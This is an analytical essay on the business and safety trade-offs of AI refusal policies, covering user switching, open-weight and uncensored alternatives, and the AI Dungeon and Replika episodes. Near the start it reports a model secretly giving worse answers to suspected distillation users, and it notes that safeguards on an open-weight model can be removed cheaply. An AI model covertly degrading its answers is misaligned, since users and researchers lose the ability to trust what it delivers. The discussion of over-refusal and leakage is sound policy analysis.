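People whose work falls in a restricted area may still find the product unsuitable. Anthropic warns that users of its Fable models should expect frequent fallbacks even for routine cybersecurity tasks. With Opus 5 and 5.5, a classifier can also react to text the user never typed, such as a file or web page the model has read. Users can't easily avoid an interruption if they don't know what caused it.

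Anthropic also tried weakening some answers without telling anyone. At launch, Fable 5 gave worse answers to suspected attempts at distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). Critics objected that people could no longer tell whether they were getting the model's best answers, and researchers worried that the hidden change would distort their tests.

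Anthropic apologised within days and switched to a visible fallback (WinBuzzer, 2026). The episode suggests that hiding a safeguard can cause a backlash out of proportion to the number of requests involved, because any user might suspect that their own answers were affected. However, attackers can probe visible safeguards more easily.

A developer that uses routing should count fallbacks alongside refusals. Otherwise, its refusal rate could fall to nearly zero while many users still got worse answers than they could get from a rival.

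## Assess open-weight models and other less restricted alternatives

When an assistant refuses a request, the user can try a laxer company's assistant, an open-weight model, or a service that hosts one without restrictions. The last two don't respond to pressure the way a rival company does, so a developer needs to assess them separately.

### How an open-weight model differs from a rival

A lax rival may tighten its rules, go out of business or disappear from app stores, as Parler did, but a developer can't take back model weights that people have already downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer that releases weights permanently loses the ability to withdraw the model, monitor its use, ban users or repair its safeguards.

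Copies also remain available after attempts to remove them. For *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 10a Labs (2026) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, for versions altered to refuse less. It found 3,471, along with another 8,164 repackaged copies of them. One account with 936 of the copies has since disappeared from the site, but the models are still available elsewhere.

The price of an open-weight model tends to fall towards the cost of running it, because any company can host it and undercut the others. Licences can limit this fall, since some now require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. AISI compared pairs of models on cybersecurity tasks that both solved every time. At advertised prices, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro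 cost $0.28.

An open-weight model usually comes with a refusal policy. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models tested. But whoever runs the model can change these restrictions.

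Advertisers and payment firms have no leverage over the weights, but they can put pressure on a business that sells access to a model, because it needs a way to take payments. An open-weight model also works just as well for one person alone, unlike the unmoderated fringe platform in Rendo's model, which needed other users to make it worth joining.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.

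An average over several months is therefore more informative than one day's figure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026, roughly the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also from Epoch AI, suggests that the lag is longer in cybersecurity.

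| What the comparison covers | Open-weight model | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | Raschka |
| General ability, best American model, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 6 | Raschka |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | The best at each date | 4 | Epoch AI |
| General ability, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 | CAISI |
| Cybersecurity, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 | AISI |
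| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | Barry |

Some of these figures may be too low, because developers can tune models to public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. CAISI's results show a similar pattern. On a well-known public software engineering test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On a private test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 78.

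How much the lag matters depends on the request. Someone who wants to break into a well-defended network may need an ability that only the newest models have. Writing erotic fiction doesn't require a recent breakthrough, so a lag of four months, or even a year, does almost nothing to help a developer that refuses such requests keep its users.

### What it takes to use one

The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer. CAISI, for instance, ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. People who want a model on their own machine have to use a smaller one, which puts them perhaps a year behind. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the models that fit on a consumer graphics card in August 2025 matched the best models from a year or less before. The people who alter models seem to have home users in mind, since 41 per cent of the models and copies that 10a Labs found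 were small enough to run on an ordinary laptop or graphics card.

Hosted services remove most of the effort. Venice.ai, for example, offers 144 models, including some it advertises as uncensored. Its prices for software developers start at 20 cents per million tokens of input (roughly 750,000 English words) for an uncensored text model and 50 cents for one meant for roleplay. Those prices will deter almost nobody, but a user still has to learn that the service exists, pay another company and trust it with private conversations.

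Venice.ai also sells access to mainstream models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. That makes it a greater threat to a strict provider's consumer app than a site with only a poor uncensored model, because users who come for the few requests the strict provider refuses can move the rest of their requests there too. The strict developer would then lose the subscriber but might still earn something from Venice.ai's payments for its model.

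### How much of the use is for refused material?

The best usage data come from the model marketplace OpenRouter. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. By late 2025, open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic, and roleplay made up about 52 per cent of that third. The study suggests that people choose open-weight models for roleplay partly because content filters constrain these models less.

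But most roleplay is not material that closed providers refuse. Across all models, 15.4 per cent of roleplay tokens carried an "adult" label, while nearly 60 per cent counted as role-playing games. If the adult share was the same on open-weight models, adult material made up about 8 per cent of their use (0.52 × 0.154). Open-weight models handled 58 per cent of all roleplay, so even if they had handled all the adult roleplay, it would have made up about 14 per cent of their use.

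Both figures could be too low. The software that assigned the labels read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, so it would miss a story that became explicit later. OpenRouter also can't see what people do with models on their own computers, where they have the most privacy. The label doesn't cover other refused material, such as help with fraud.

Closed models still handled 42 per cent of roleplay in late 2025, down from about 70 per cent in May. Open-weight models have since grown across OpenRouter as a whole. The investor Tunguz puts their share of traffic at 69 per cent in a 2026 snapshot that covers only named models. That growth isn't broken down by purpose, so it doesn't show whether demand for refused material has risen.

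Surveys of altered models measure supply better than demand. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 uncensored models, less than 2 per cent of the more than 700,000 models on Hugging Face. They averaged 15,461 downloads, which implies about 179 million in total. By comparison, *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 leading open models between November 2023 and March 2026.

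Those totals cover different periods, and one person or program can download a model many times. The average is also misleading because a few popular models account for much of the total, and only 8 per cent of the uncensored models had more than 10,000 downloads.

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications built with such models. General chatbots made up 37 per cent of them, cybersecurity tools 16 per cent and document processing another 16 per cent. Only 92 applications, about 6 per cent, were for sexual roleplay or stories. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud.

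An AI model did the classifying and nobody checked the results, so these shares are approximate. They also count applications, not users. The applications had a total of about 11,600 "stars", GitHub's version of likes, or an average of seven each, which suggests that few people use most of them.

### Why companies adopt Chinese open-weight models

Businesses are adopting open-weight models quickly. In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They attributed the adoption of Chinese models to cost, customization and performance close to that of the best models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The growth of open-weight models is therefore not clear evidence that strict rules drive customers away.

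The companies' own statements mostly agree. Airbnb said publicly that it relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", a statement the chairs quoted in an April letter to the company (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Thomson Reuters moved some document review from Claude to a model it had built on Qwen. Its technology chief cited lower cost and the benefits of specializing a model, Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes an executive who says cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks.

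At that ratio, price can matter more than refusals. In the earlier example, a firm spent $20,000 a month on an API and another $4,000 handling refused requests by hand. A model at a fiftieth of the price would save it $19,600 a month even if it refused the same requests.

The three companies are also unlikely to have chosen these models to avoid refusals. They used them for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day between the company and its guests and hosts. An ordinary assistant would have little reason to refuse routine requests in that setting, such as a question about a late check-in.

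Customization is a more ambiguous motive. It usually means training a model on a company's own documents, but it could also mean loosening the model's restrictions. A cybersecurity firm might cite "customization" when it leaves a closed model whose classifiers keep interrupting its work. To tell the two meanings apart, a developer could check whether the business customers it lost had received more refusals than similar customers who stayed. If they had not, it should leave those losses out of any estimate of the business lost to its refusal policy.

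### What a legal minimum would change

Suppose a law required every company that offers an AI assistant to refuse a certain class of requests. A user could not avoid the refusal by moving to a rival that the law covers. In the earlier inequality, the user's loss from the refusal, *c*, would be the same at both companies and would cancel out. The user would switch only for better quality or a lower price, as before the law.

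The next table gives an example in which a user loses 2 points from a refusal policy and 1 point from moving to another provider. The third column compares the alternative's quality and convenience with the strict provider's, across everything the user does.

| Where the user could move | Refusal cost avoided | Quality and convenience | Net gain from moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equally good rival, with no law | 2 | 0 | 1 |
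| The same rival, with a law that binds it | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| An open-weight model, if the user's other work needs the best model | 2 | −3 | −2 |
| An open-weight model, if the user's other requests are easy | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The law keeps the user from switching to the rival, but the user can still switch to an open-weight model if its lower quality hardly matters to them. The law does even less to prevent leakage, where the user takes only the refused request elsewhere, because even a mediocre open-weight model is better than a refusal for that request.

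The minimum also protects a developer only for the refusals the law requires. If the developer refuses more, it again risks losing users over the extra refusals.

Existing American measures do not amount to such a minimum. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk leaves out open models. A review before release also doesn't specify which requests a developer should refuse. The House chairs recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. That would restrict some business customers but would not stop private individuals from downloading them.

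A law could restrict part of the supply of open-weight models through the companies that host them and the sites that distribute them. Three accounts made 52 per cent of the repackaged copies that 10a Labs found, so action against a few large distributors would affect more of the supply than action against the many people who alter models. It could not remove copies already on people's computers.

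China's government may do more than American law to limit the supply of new models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging policy under which the most advanced models would need a security review before release, and the most sensitive would stay in China. If Chinese developers had released nothing since mid-2026, people outside China would now depend on Amazon Ergo and other American models for recent progress. On Raschka's figures, the lag would be about six months instead of three.

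A developer that blames its rivals for its lax refusal policy has a commercial reason to support a minimum standard that would bind them too. If it opposes even a well-designed standard because open-weight models would remain available, it is instead arguing that refusing achieves nothing.

### Is refusing futile if the material is available elsewhere?

On the futility argument, a refused user simply gets the same material from another source, so the strict provider loses business and prevents no harm. This is complete leakage, and the argument is correct whenever leakage really is complete. Whether it is depends on two quantities. Let *f* be the share of refused requests that people successfully take elsewhere, and *h* the harm that the substitute allows, as a fraction of the harm the strict provider's answer would have allowed. The refusal then prevents a share of the harm equal to

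1 − *f* × *h*

Suppose an assistant refuses 1,000 equally harmful requests, and people get answers to 400 of them elsewhere that are half as useful for doing harm as the assistant's would have been. The refusals would then prevent 80 per cent of the harm. If people got answers to 900 of them elsewhere, and those answers were as useful as the assistant's, the refusals would prevent only 10 per cent.

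Friction lowers *f*, because many people who make a private request on impulse won't look for another service, pay for it and trust it with that request. But the people who do move tend to be the keenest. The replacement site for r/The_Donald, for instance, had about half as many posters as the subreddit but nearly as many posts.

The average can also mislead if the most dangerous users behave differently from the rest. Suppose ten of the 1,000 requests come from people determined to do serious harm, and the rest from people who are merely curious. All ten may find another model even if nearly everyone else gives up. If so, friction prevents none of the serious harm, and refusal protects people only if *h* is low, meaning that the substitute is less capable.

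That protection is temporary but can still be valuable. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for people who defend computer systems. For example, if an open-weight model gains a dangerous ability five months after closed ones, a company that can fix its systems in three months is ready in time, while one that needs a year will be exposed for seven months.

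The lag can be short even for the most dangerous abilities. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House report, which recounts this, adds that someone could remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing.

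Unrestricted models also help some of the people refusals are meant to protect. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same Next Web article replies that a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. If Delangue is right, refusing legitimate security work does harm that the formula leaves out, and verified access for professionals would reduce that harm.

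The futility argument is strongest when several companies offer the same thing. If five equally good assistants all write the same kind of harmful text, the first to refuse prevents very little, because its users have four easy alternatives. Each company can truthfully make this argument about the other four. But if all five refused, users would be left with open-weight models and unrestricted services. Switching would then take more effort and the models would be less capable, which would start to reduce the harm.

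## Estimate how many users a stricter policy would lose

To put numbers into the earlier inequality, its terms need a common unit. A convenient one is the total value a user gets from the service. If someone would pay up to $50 a month for an assistant, and the requests that a new policy refuses account for $15 of that, the refusals cost that person 0.30. A user who can use only one provider then leaves when

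*f* > *q* + *s* + *a* × *d*

- *f* is the part of the value that the strict provider refuses. (In the futility formula, the same letter stood for the share of refused requests that people take elsewhere.)
- *q* is the strict provider's lead in quality and price, which is negative if the rival is better.
- *s* is the switching cost.
- *a* × *d* is the network benefit. Here *a* is the value of having all the other users on the same service, and *d* is the strict provider's share of users minus the lax provider's.

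Users incur the switching cost once, while the other terms recur every month, so the estimate has to spread *s* over the period a user thinks ahead. Suppose moving takes an afternoon that the user values at $60, and the assistant is worth $600 a year. Then *s* is 0.10 for someone who thinks a year ahead. For someone who thinks only a month ahead, *s* is 1.2, and no refusal would make that person leave.

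The three cases below use invented numbers. They illustrate how the terms interact and are not forecasts for any company.

### Case 1: a general assistant

A private assistant has no network effects, so *a* is zero. Suppose 2 per cent of users rely heavily on the assistant for things it would refuse under the new policy, and lose 0.30. The rest are refused only occasionally and lose 0.005. The strict provider's quality lead is 0.05.

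With a switching cost of 0.10, the reasons to stay add up to 0.15, so only the 2 per cent leave. With a switching cost of 0.30, nobody leaves. If the switching cost and the quality lead are both zero, even a loss of 0.005 makes everyone leave.

Switching costs matter here only for the heavy users, who make up 2 per cent, because the quality lead alone is ten times what the other users lose. The heavy users stay only if *s* is at least 0.25, so a developer that raised *s* from 0.10 to 0.20 by making chat histories harder to export would not keep any more users. Partial answers might work better. If they preserved just over half the value of the refused requests, *f* would fall below 0.15 and the heavy users would stay even with *s* at 0.10.

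Users have different tastes, whereas the result in which everyone leaves assumes that they all have the same ones. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated users' preferences from about 115,000 comparisons on Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. For 53 per cent of users, the best of ten models was not the one that was best for the average user.

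The next table therefore also shows the results when users' values of *q* are spread evenly from 0.25 below the average to 0.25 above it. It assumes that anyone who would have gained by leaving before the new policy has already left.

| Average quality lead | Switching cost | Users lost if *q* is the same for all | Users lost if *q* varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 2% | 2.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0% | 0.8% |
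| 0 | 0 | 100% | 4.0% |

The extreme results disappear. In the first row, three-quarters of the heavy users leave, which accounts for 1.5 of the 2.7 percentage points lost. The other 1.2 points come from ordinary users who have almost no preference between the two assistants, so an occasional refusal is enough to make them switch.

### Case 2: a platform for user-made characters

Suppose a platform where people chat with characters written by other users bans romantic characters. The ban lowers the platform's value by 0.30 for 60 per cent of users and by 0.005 for the rest. The quality lead is 0.03 and *a* is 0.20. Everyone starts on the strict platform, so *d* is 1 and the network benefit is 0.20.

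With no switching cost, the reasons to stay add up to 0.23, and the 60 per cent leave. The strict platform then has 40 per cent of users and the lax one 60, so *d* is −0.20 and the network benefit is −0.04. This outweighs the quality lead, so the remaining users leave too, although they hardly cared about the ban. A switching cost of 0.10 raises the initial total to 0.33, and nobody leaves.

| Switching cost | The 60% who lose 0.30 | The 40% who lose 0.005 |
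|---|---|---|
| Below 0.015 | Leave | Follow |
| 0.015 to just under 0.07 | Leave | Stay |
| 0.07 or more | Stay | Stay |

Without network effects, the platform would lose 60 per cent of its users whether the switching cost was zero or 0.10. With them, it would lose either all of its users or none. Since an error of a few hundredths in *s* can switch the prediction between these outcomes, the owner of such a platform should use a range of values for *s*.

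The loss also depends on the size of the affected group. With no switching cost, the indifferent users follow only if more than about 56 per cent of all users leave first. The platform would therefore lose only half its users if a ban drove away half, but would lose all of them if it drove away 60 per cent.

Nobody leaves at a switching cost of 0.10, partly because each user decides alone. If the 60 per cent moved together, they would take most of the network with them, so each would give up only 0.08 of network benefit. Each user's reasons to stay would then add up to 0.21, less than the 0.30 they lose to the ban. A few popular authors might be able to organise such a move, as the moderators of r/The_Donald did.

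### Case 3: users who can open a second account

Suppose a heavy user from case 1, with a switching cost of 0.10, can also use both assistants. Opening a free account with the rival takes an effort of 0.02.

| What the user does | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stays and drops the refused requests | *f* | 0.30 |
| Switches completely | 0.05 + 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Takes only the refused requests to the rival | 0.02 + 0.30 × 0.05 | 0.035 |

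The user gives up so little with the third option because they accept the rival's lower quality only for the refused requests. The developer keeps the user but loses those requests.

Switching costs don't affect the result in this case, because even without them a user who switched completely would lose 0.05, which is more than 0.035. The cost of a second account does affect it. At 0.02, it deters ordinary users, who would lose only 0.005 by dropping their refused requests. Heavy users still open a second account, and they account for 55 per cent of the total value refused, so leakage is about 55 per cent. If a second account cost nothing, ordinary users would also take their refused requests elsewhere, and leakage would be complete.

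Many people already have an account with a rival assistant. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey in which about 43 per cent of American users gave different tasks to different assistants, although Apptopia found that only 14 per cent regularly used more than one chatbot app.

Switching is getting easier for businesses because of routing, in which software sends each request to the most suitable model. Axios' *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* (2026) reports that the marketplace OpenRouter had 8 million users in May. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenRouter also lets software developers name a fallback model for certain conditions. If a customer's software treated a refusal as one of those conditions, the request would automatically go to another provider.

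The result changes if the rival charges for the refused material. Suppose the heavy user already pays $20 a month for the strict assistant, and the rival charges another $20. That is 0.40 of the $50 the service is worth, so a second subscription costs more than the refused requests are worth to the user. Switching completely still costs 0.15, because the user can cancel the first subscription. The developer therefore loses the user as well as the requests. Switching costs matter again in this case, since at 0.30 the user would stay and drop the requests.

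### Where to get each number

#### The value of what the policy refuses

A developer's logs show how many requests a policy would affect, but not how much those requests are worth to the users who make them. A survey like Zou's could estimate that. Zou asked 1,999 Americans to choose between pairs of hypothetical subscription plans that differed in price and in how they handled data. From their choices, Zou calculated that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers from reading their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training.

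A developer could include "writes erotic fiction" as a feature of some plans and estimate its value in the same way. To convert that dollar value into a share, it would also need the total value of the service. It could estimate that total by paying people to give up their assistant for a month, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with social media.

People in such surveys have nothing at stake, so Zou treats the dollar figures as relative valuations rather than market prices. The figures also vary by task: users would pay $9.45 to avoid human review of tasks that were not sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones. If refusals work similarly, an average would understate *f* for people who use an assistant for private matters.

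#### The quality lead

Arena votes show how much *q* varies between users, but not how large it is as a share of value, because voters don't pay for the answers. The lead also depends on the task. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for only 7 per cent of users but for 33 per cent of those who used AI for coding. A developer should therefore estimate *q* for the users its policy affects, and include everything they would give up by leaving.

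New releases provide a rough test of how readily customers change companies for a better model. Demirer and colleagues, extending Fradkin's earlier work on OpenRouter, studied Anthropic's release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Use of the previous Claude model fell almost as much as use of the new one rose, while use of GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash had gained users earlier that month without an obvious loss to other models.

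Older models also kept some of their users, even though changing models on OpenRouter is easy. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* suggests three possible reasons: testing a new model may take more effort than it seems, customers may have built their software around the old one, or the models may suit different purposes. The first two belong in *s* and the third in *q*. Only the sum of *s* and *q* matters for existing users, but *s* doesn't apply to newcomers, so a developer has to separate the two to predict what newcomers will choose.

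#### Reactions to price

Studies of price changes can help check the estimate for business customers. Demirer and colleagues estimated that when a company hosting an open-weight model raises its price by 10 per cent, use of the model through that company falls by about 11 per cent. If a developer refuses 2 per cent of a customer's requests under a new policy but still charges for them, the price of each useful answer rises by about 2 per cent. On this estimate, use would fall by about 2.2 per cent.

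That figure is probably too high for a refusal that affects all customers equally, because the customers in the study could get the same model from another host. It would be far too low for a customer whose main task the policy refuses.

Lisk's student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), groups each company's models by price and quality and finds a weaker reaction to price, with a 10 per cent rise reducing use by about 8 per cent. Lisk had to assume how much of the market lies outside OpenRouter, and a different assumption gave a fall of 11 per cent.

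Lisk's main finding held up better. When a product's price rose, customers were about 15 times as likely to increase their use of another product of the same kind, open or proprietary, as one of the other kind. For a proprietary developer, this suggests measuring *q* against other proprietary models. But people who leave over refusals may behave differently from people who leave over price, because an open-weight model may be the only one that does what they want.

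#### The switching cost

The extra price customers pay to stay with a provider is a rough minimum for the value of its quality advantage, if any, plus the switching cost. Nagle and Yue (2025) found in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that closed models handled 80 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic at about six times the price of open ones, though they performed only about 10 per cent better. Some customers stayed even when an open model was both cheaper and better.

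Suppose a firm pays $6,000 for a closed model when an open one would cost $1,000, and the work is worth $50,000 to it. The firm gives up $5,000 by staying, so its other reasons for staying are worth at least that much, or 0.10 of the work's value. This holds only if the firm knows about the cheaper model, and Nagle and Yue could not separate lack of information from switching costs and brand loyalty.

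Their figures are also from 2025, and open-weight models have since gained a much larger share of OpenRouter's traffic. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that use of open-weight and Chinese models rose sharply in the eighteen months after January 2025, but use of closed models also kept growing. The change in share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that customers abandoned closed models.

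Habit makes the switching cost *s* harder to measure. *Dynamic Consumer Demand at Large Scale* (2026), a study of grocery shopping, warns that models which ignore habit make shoppers look less sensitive to price than they are. A developer can reduce this problem by comparing existing users with newcomers, who have no habit yet. If a rival wins a third of newcomers with a discount of $5 a month but needs a discount of $15 to win a third of existing users, the switching cost is about $10 a month. This estimate may be too high, since many existing users stayed because they liked the product.

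Memory may add less to *s* than it appears to, because users can paste a description of their tastes into a rival assistant. Fradkin and colleagues added such a description for each user to the instructions of the model that was best for the average user. They estimate that users would prefer the resulting answer to the model's original one 68 per cent of the time. A rival can also learn a user's tastes quickly. In a simulation, 40 votes were enough to achieve 58 per cent of the possible gain from knowing them. Facts about a user's life or work would take longer to replace.

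#### The network benefit

For a social product, a developer can ask how much less money people would want for giving it up if other users gave it up too. In the experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues, the amount fell by 32 per cent for TikTok and 23 per cent for Instagram, which suggests values of *a* slightly above the 0.20 in case 2. The true values could be higher, because only the participating students at each university would have left, not all of a student's contacts.

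### How estimates go wrong

A developer should apply the leaving condition to each group of users separately and then add up the results, because an average can hide the users who leave. In case 1, the average user loses only 0.011 to refusals, far less than the 0.15 needed to make anyone leave, yet 2 per cent of users do. The mistake is worse in case 2, where the average loss is 0.18 and the reasons to stay add up to 0.23. A developer using the average would predict that the platform keeps all its users, but with no switching cost they all leave.

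Votes against refusals don't measure how many users would leave. A voter on Arena judges a single request, so in the leaving condition *f* is close to 1 and *s* is zero. The heavy user in case 1 might vote against the strict assistant on every refused request and still keep the account. The drop-off that Kireyev measured within conversations doesn't count lost accounts either. It can also change as the users change, so Kireyev suggests repeating the measurement regularly, for example every quarter.

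Protests can mislead in the same way. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analysed posts from a campaign to keep GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The lack of an equivalent alternative made up 17 per cent of the reasons people gave. Someone who believes there is no equivalent has an unusually strong reason to complain, but may have no better product to switch to.

Many estimates also leave out the users a strict policy attracts, for whom *f* is negative. Suppose that in case 1, 5 per cent of the rival's users are parents or companies that value the new policy at 0.20. They switch, because that value plus the quality lead of 0.05 exceeds the switching cost of 0.10. If the two providers are the same size, the strict one loses 2 per cent of its users and gains 5 per cent. But if the rival is only a fifth as large, the gain is 1 per cent and the strict provider shrinks. A dominant developer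 therefore has less to gain this way, because its rivals have fewer users for it to win.

Such gains may also take time, because people may not know how careful an assistant is until they have used it. In Zou's survey, 41 per cent of people who knew of Claude but didn't use it ranked it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76 per cent of its users. Some of that gap must arise because people are more likely to use an assistant they already trust.

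Leaving out newcomers, who have no switching cost, can cause the largest error in the estimate. The error is small in case 1, because only 2 per cent of newcomers choose the lax assistant.

In case 2, newcomers can undo the result. Suppose the switching cost is 0.10, so no existing user leaves at first. Each month 5 per cent of users on both platforms stop for unrelated reasons, and newcomers with the same mix of tastes replace them. The 60 per cent of newcomers who want romantic characters join the lax platform, because their reasons to choose the strict one add up to only 0.23.

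By the third month, the lax platform has more than 7.5 per cent of all users, which brings the network benefit of staying on the strict platform below 0.17. All the existing users who want romantic characters then leave. The lax platform is now larger, so every newcomer chooses it. About fifteen months later, the strict platform is so small that its remaining users leave too.

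## Test the estimate against policy changes at AI companies

Since 2021, several AI companies have changed their refusal policies or publicly declined to, and users' reactions provide a rough test of the leaving condition. Under that condition, a provider should lose many users after adding a refusal if the refused material was a main reason for using the product (a high *f*), and few otherwise. These changes were not controlled trials, and the companies rarely say how many users left, so most of the numbers are outside estimates.

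### AI Dungeon's filter

AI Dungeon is a text adventure game in which a language model generates the story. Its maker, Latitude, launched it in late 2019, and it had over a million players within six weeks, according to Utah Business. Players could write about anything, and pornography became a main attraction. In April 2021 Latitude began testing a filter meant to stop sexual content involving minors.

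AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters* explains that OpenAI, which then provided all of the game's language models, had changed its content policy, so Latitude had to either build its own filter very quickly or adopt OpenAI's. OpenAI's filter would also have blocked sex between adults and fantasy violence. Latitude agreed with the ban on child sexual content, but says the deadline forced it to launch a rushed filter.

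The filter also blocked innocent stories. Mentioning an eight-year-old laptop could trigger it. Latitude had not warned players, who saw only an error message. Players then learned that employees could read private stories the filter had flagged. Vice reported that if a flag looked correct, moderators might read the player's other stories.

The game's rating on Google Play, once as high as 4.8, fell to 2.6. Angry players may keep playing, but some were clearly looking for a replacement. Within days, more than 6,000 people had joined the chat server of NovelAI, a new rival that had not yet released a test version. NovelAI used GPT-Neo, an open-weight model much smaller than the GPT-3 model behind AI Dungeon but outside OpenAI's control. After about three months, NovelAI had 40,000 registered users and more than 10,000 active subscribers, according to its cloud supplier, CoreWeave.

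Forty thousand is 4 per cent of AI Dungeon's first million players. The share who left could be higher, because many of that million had probably stopped playing by 2021, or lower, because some of NovelAI's users may never have played AI Dungeon. About a quarter of NovelAI's registered users were subscribers, compared with the 13 per cent of Anthropic's users who pay, which suggests that NovelAI attracted unusually keen users.

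A company with a weaker model gained thousands of paying customers within months. This is what the leaving condition predicts when a product refuses something its users came for, but it is unclear how many of these customers left Latitude because of the refusals. One player quoted by Utah Business said that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but worried that Latitude would keep extending it. Others objected to the mistaken blocks or to strangers reading their stories. A more accurate filter that kept stories private would presumably have driven away fewer people.

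Latitude also disabled the page where players had shared more than 70,000 scenarios. That removed a network benefit at about the same time as the filter raised *f*, so players had less reason to stay.

OpenAI's policy was meant to stop one kind of story, but when players moved to NovelAI, OpenAI also lost control of, and income from, all their other stories.

### Replika removes erotic role-play

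Replika is an app for talking to a virtual companion. In early February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play, and the companions began changing the subject when users suggested it. Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) describes a man who had been in a relationship with his companion for three years and had marked the two of them as "married" in the app. According to The Decoder, users complained that ads promising erotic content had drawn them in.

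Italy's data protection authority had just ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data and could fine the company up to €20 million. Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, said the company did not yet know how to make an unfiltered app safe for everyone.

In March Luka partly reversed the change. Inquirer Technology's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users* reported that anyone who had signed up before 1 February 2023 could switch back to the earlier version. There is no reliable count of how many users had left by then, so we cannot use the case to test the size of a predicted loss.

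The terms of Luka's reversal favoured existing users over newcomers. Theories of switching costs suggest that a company will do the opposite, because newcomers can choose freely while existing users are locked in. Luka probably favoured existing users because the ban had hurt them far more. A newcomer who dislikes the rules can choose another app, but existing users had lost a companion they already knew. Kuyda wrote that a common thread in their stories was that their companion's personality was gone after the update.

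This suggests that a refusal can reduce the switching cost as well as raise *f*. A long shared history keeps a user with a companion only as long as the companion behaves as it did before. Suppose a user would lose 0.30 from the ban, the app's quality lead is worth 0.05, and the history is worth 0.35. The lead and the history total 0.40, so the user should stay. But if the ban also halves the value of the history, the total falls to about 0.23 and the user leaves. A developer that measured switching costs before the change would have wrongly predicted that the user would stay.

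The problem is probably much smaller for a general assistant. If ChatGPT stopped writing erotic fiction, its memory of a user's job and allergies would be as useful as before.

### Character.AI bans open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI, the platform for user-made characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company limited these chats to two hours a day until then and planned to lower the limit gradually. The company faced growing scrutiny over sexual and emotionally intense conversations with minors. It had about 20 million monthly users, around 10 per cent of them under 18, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

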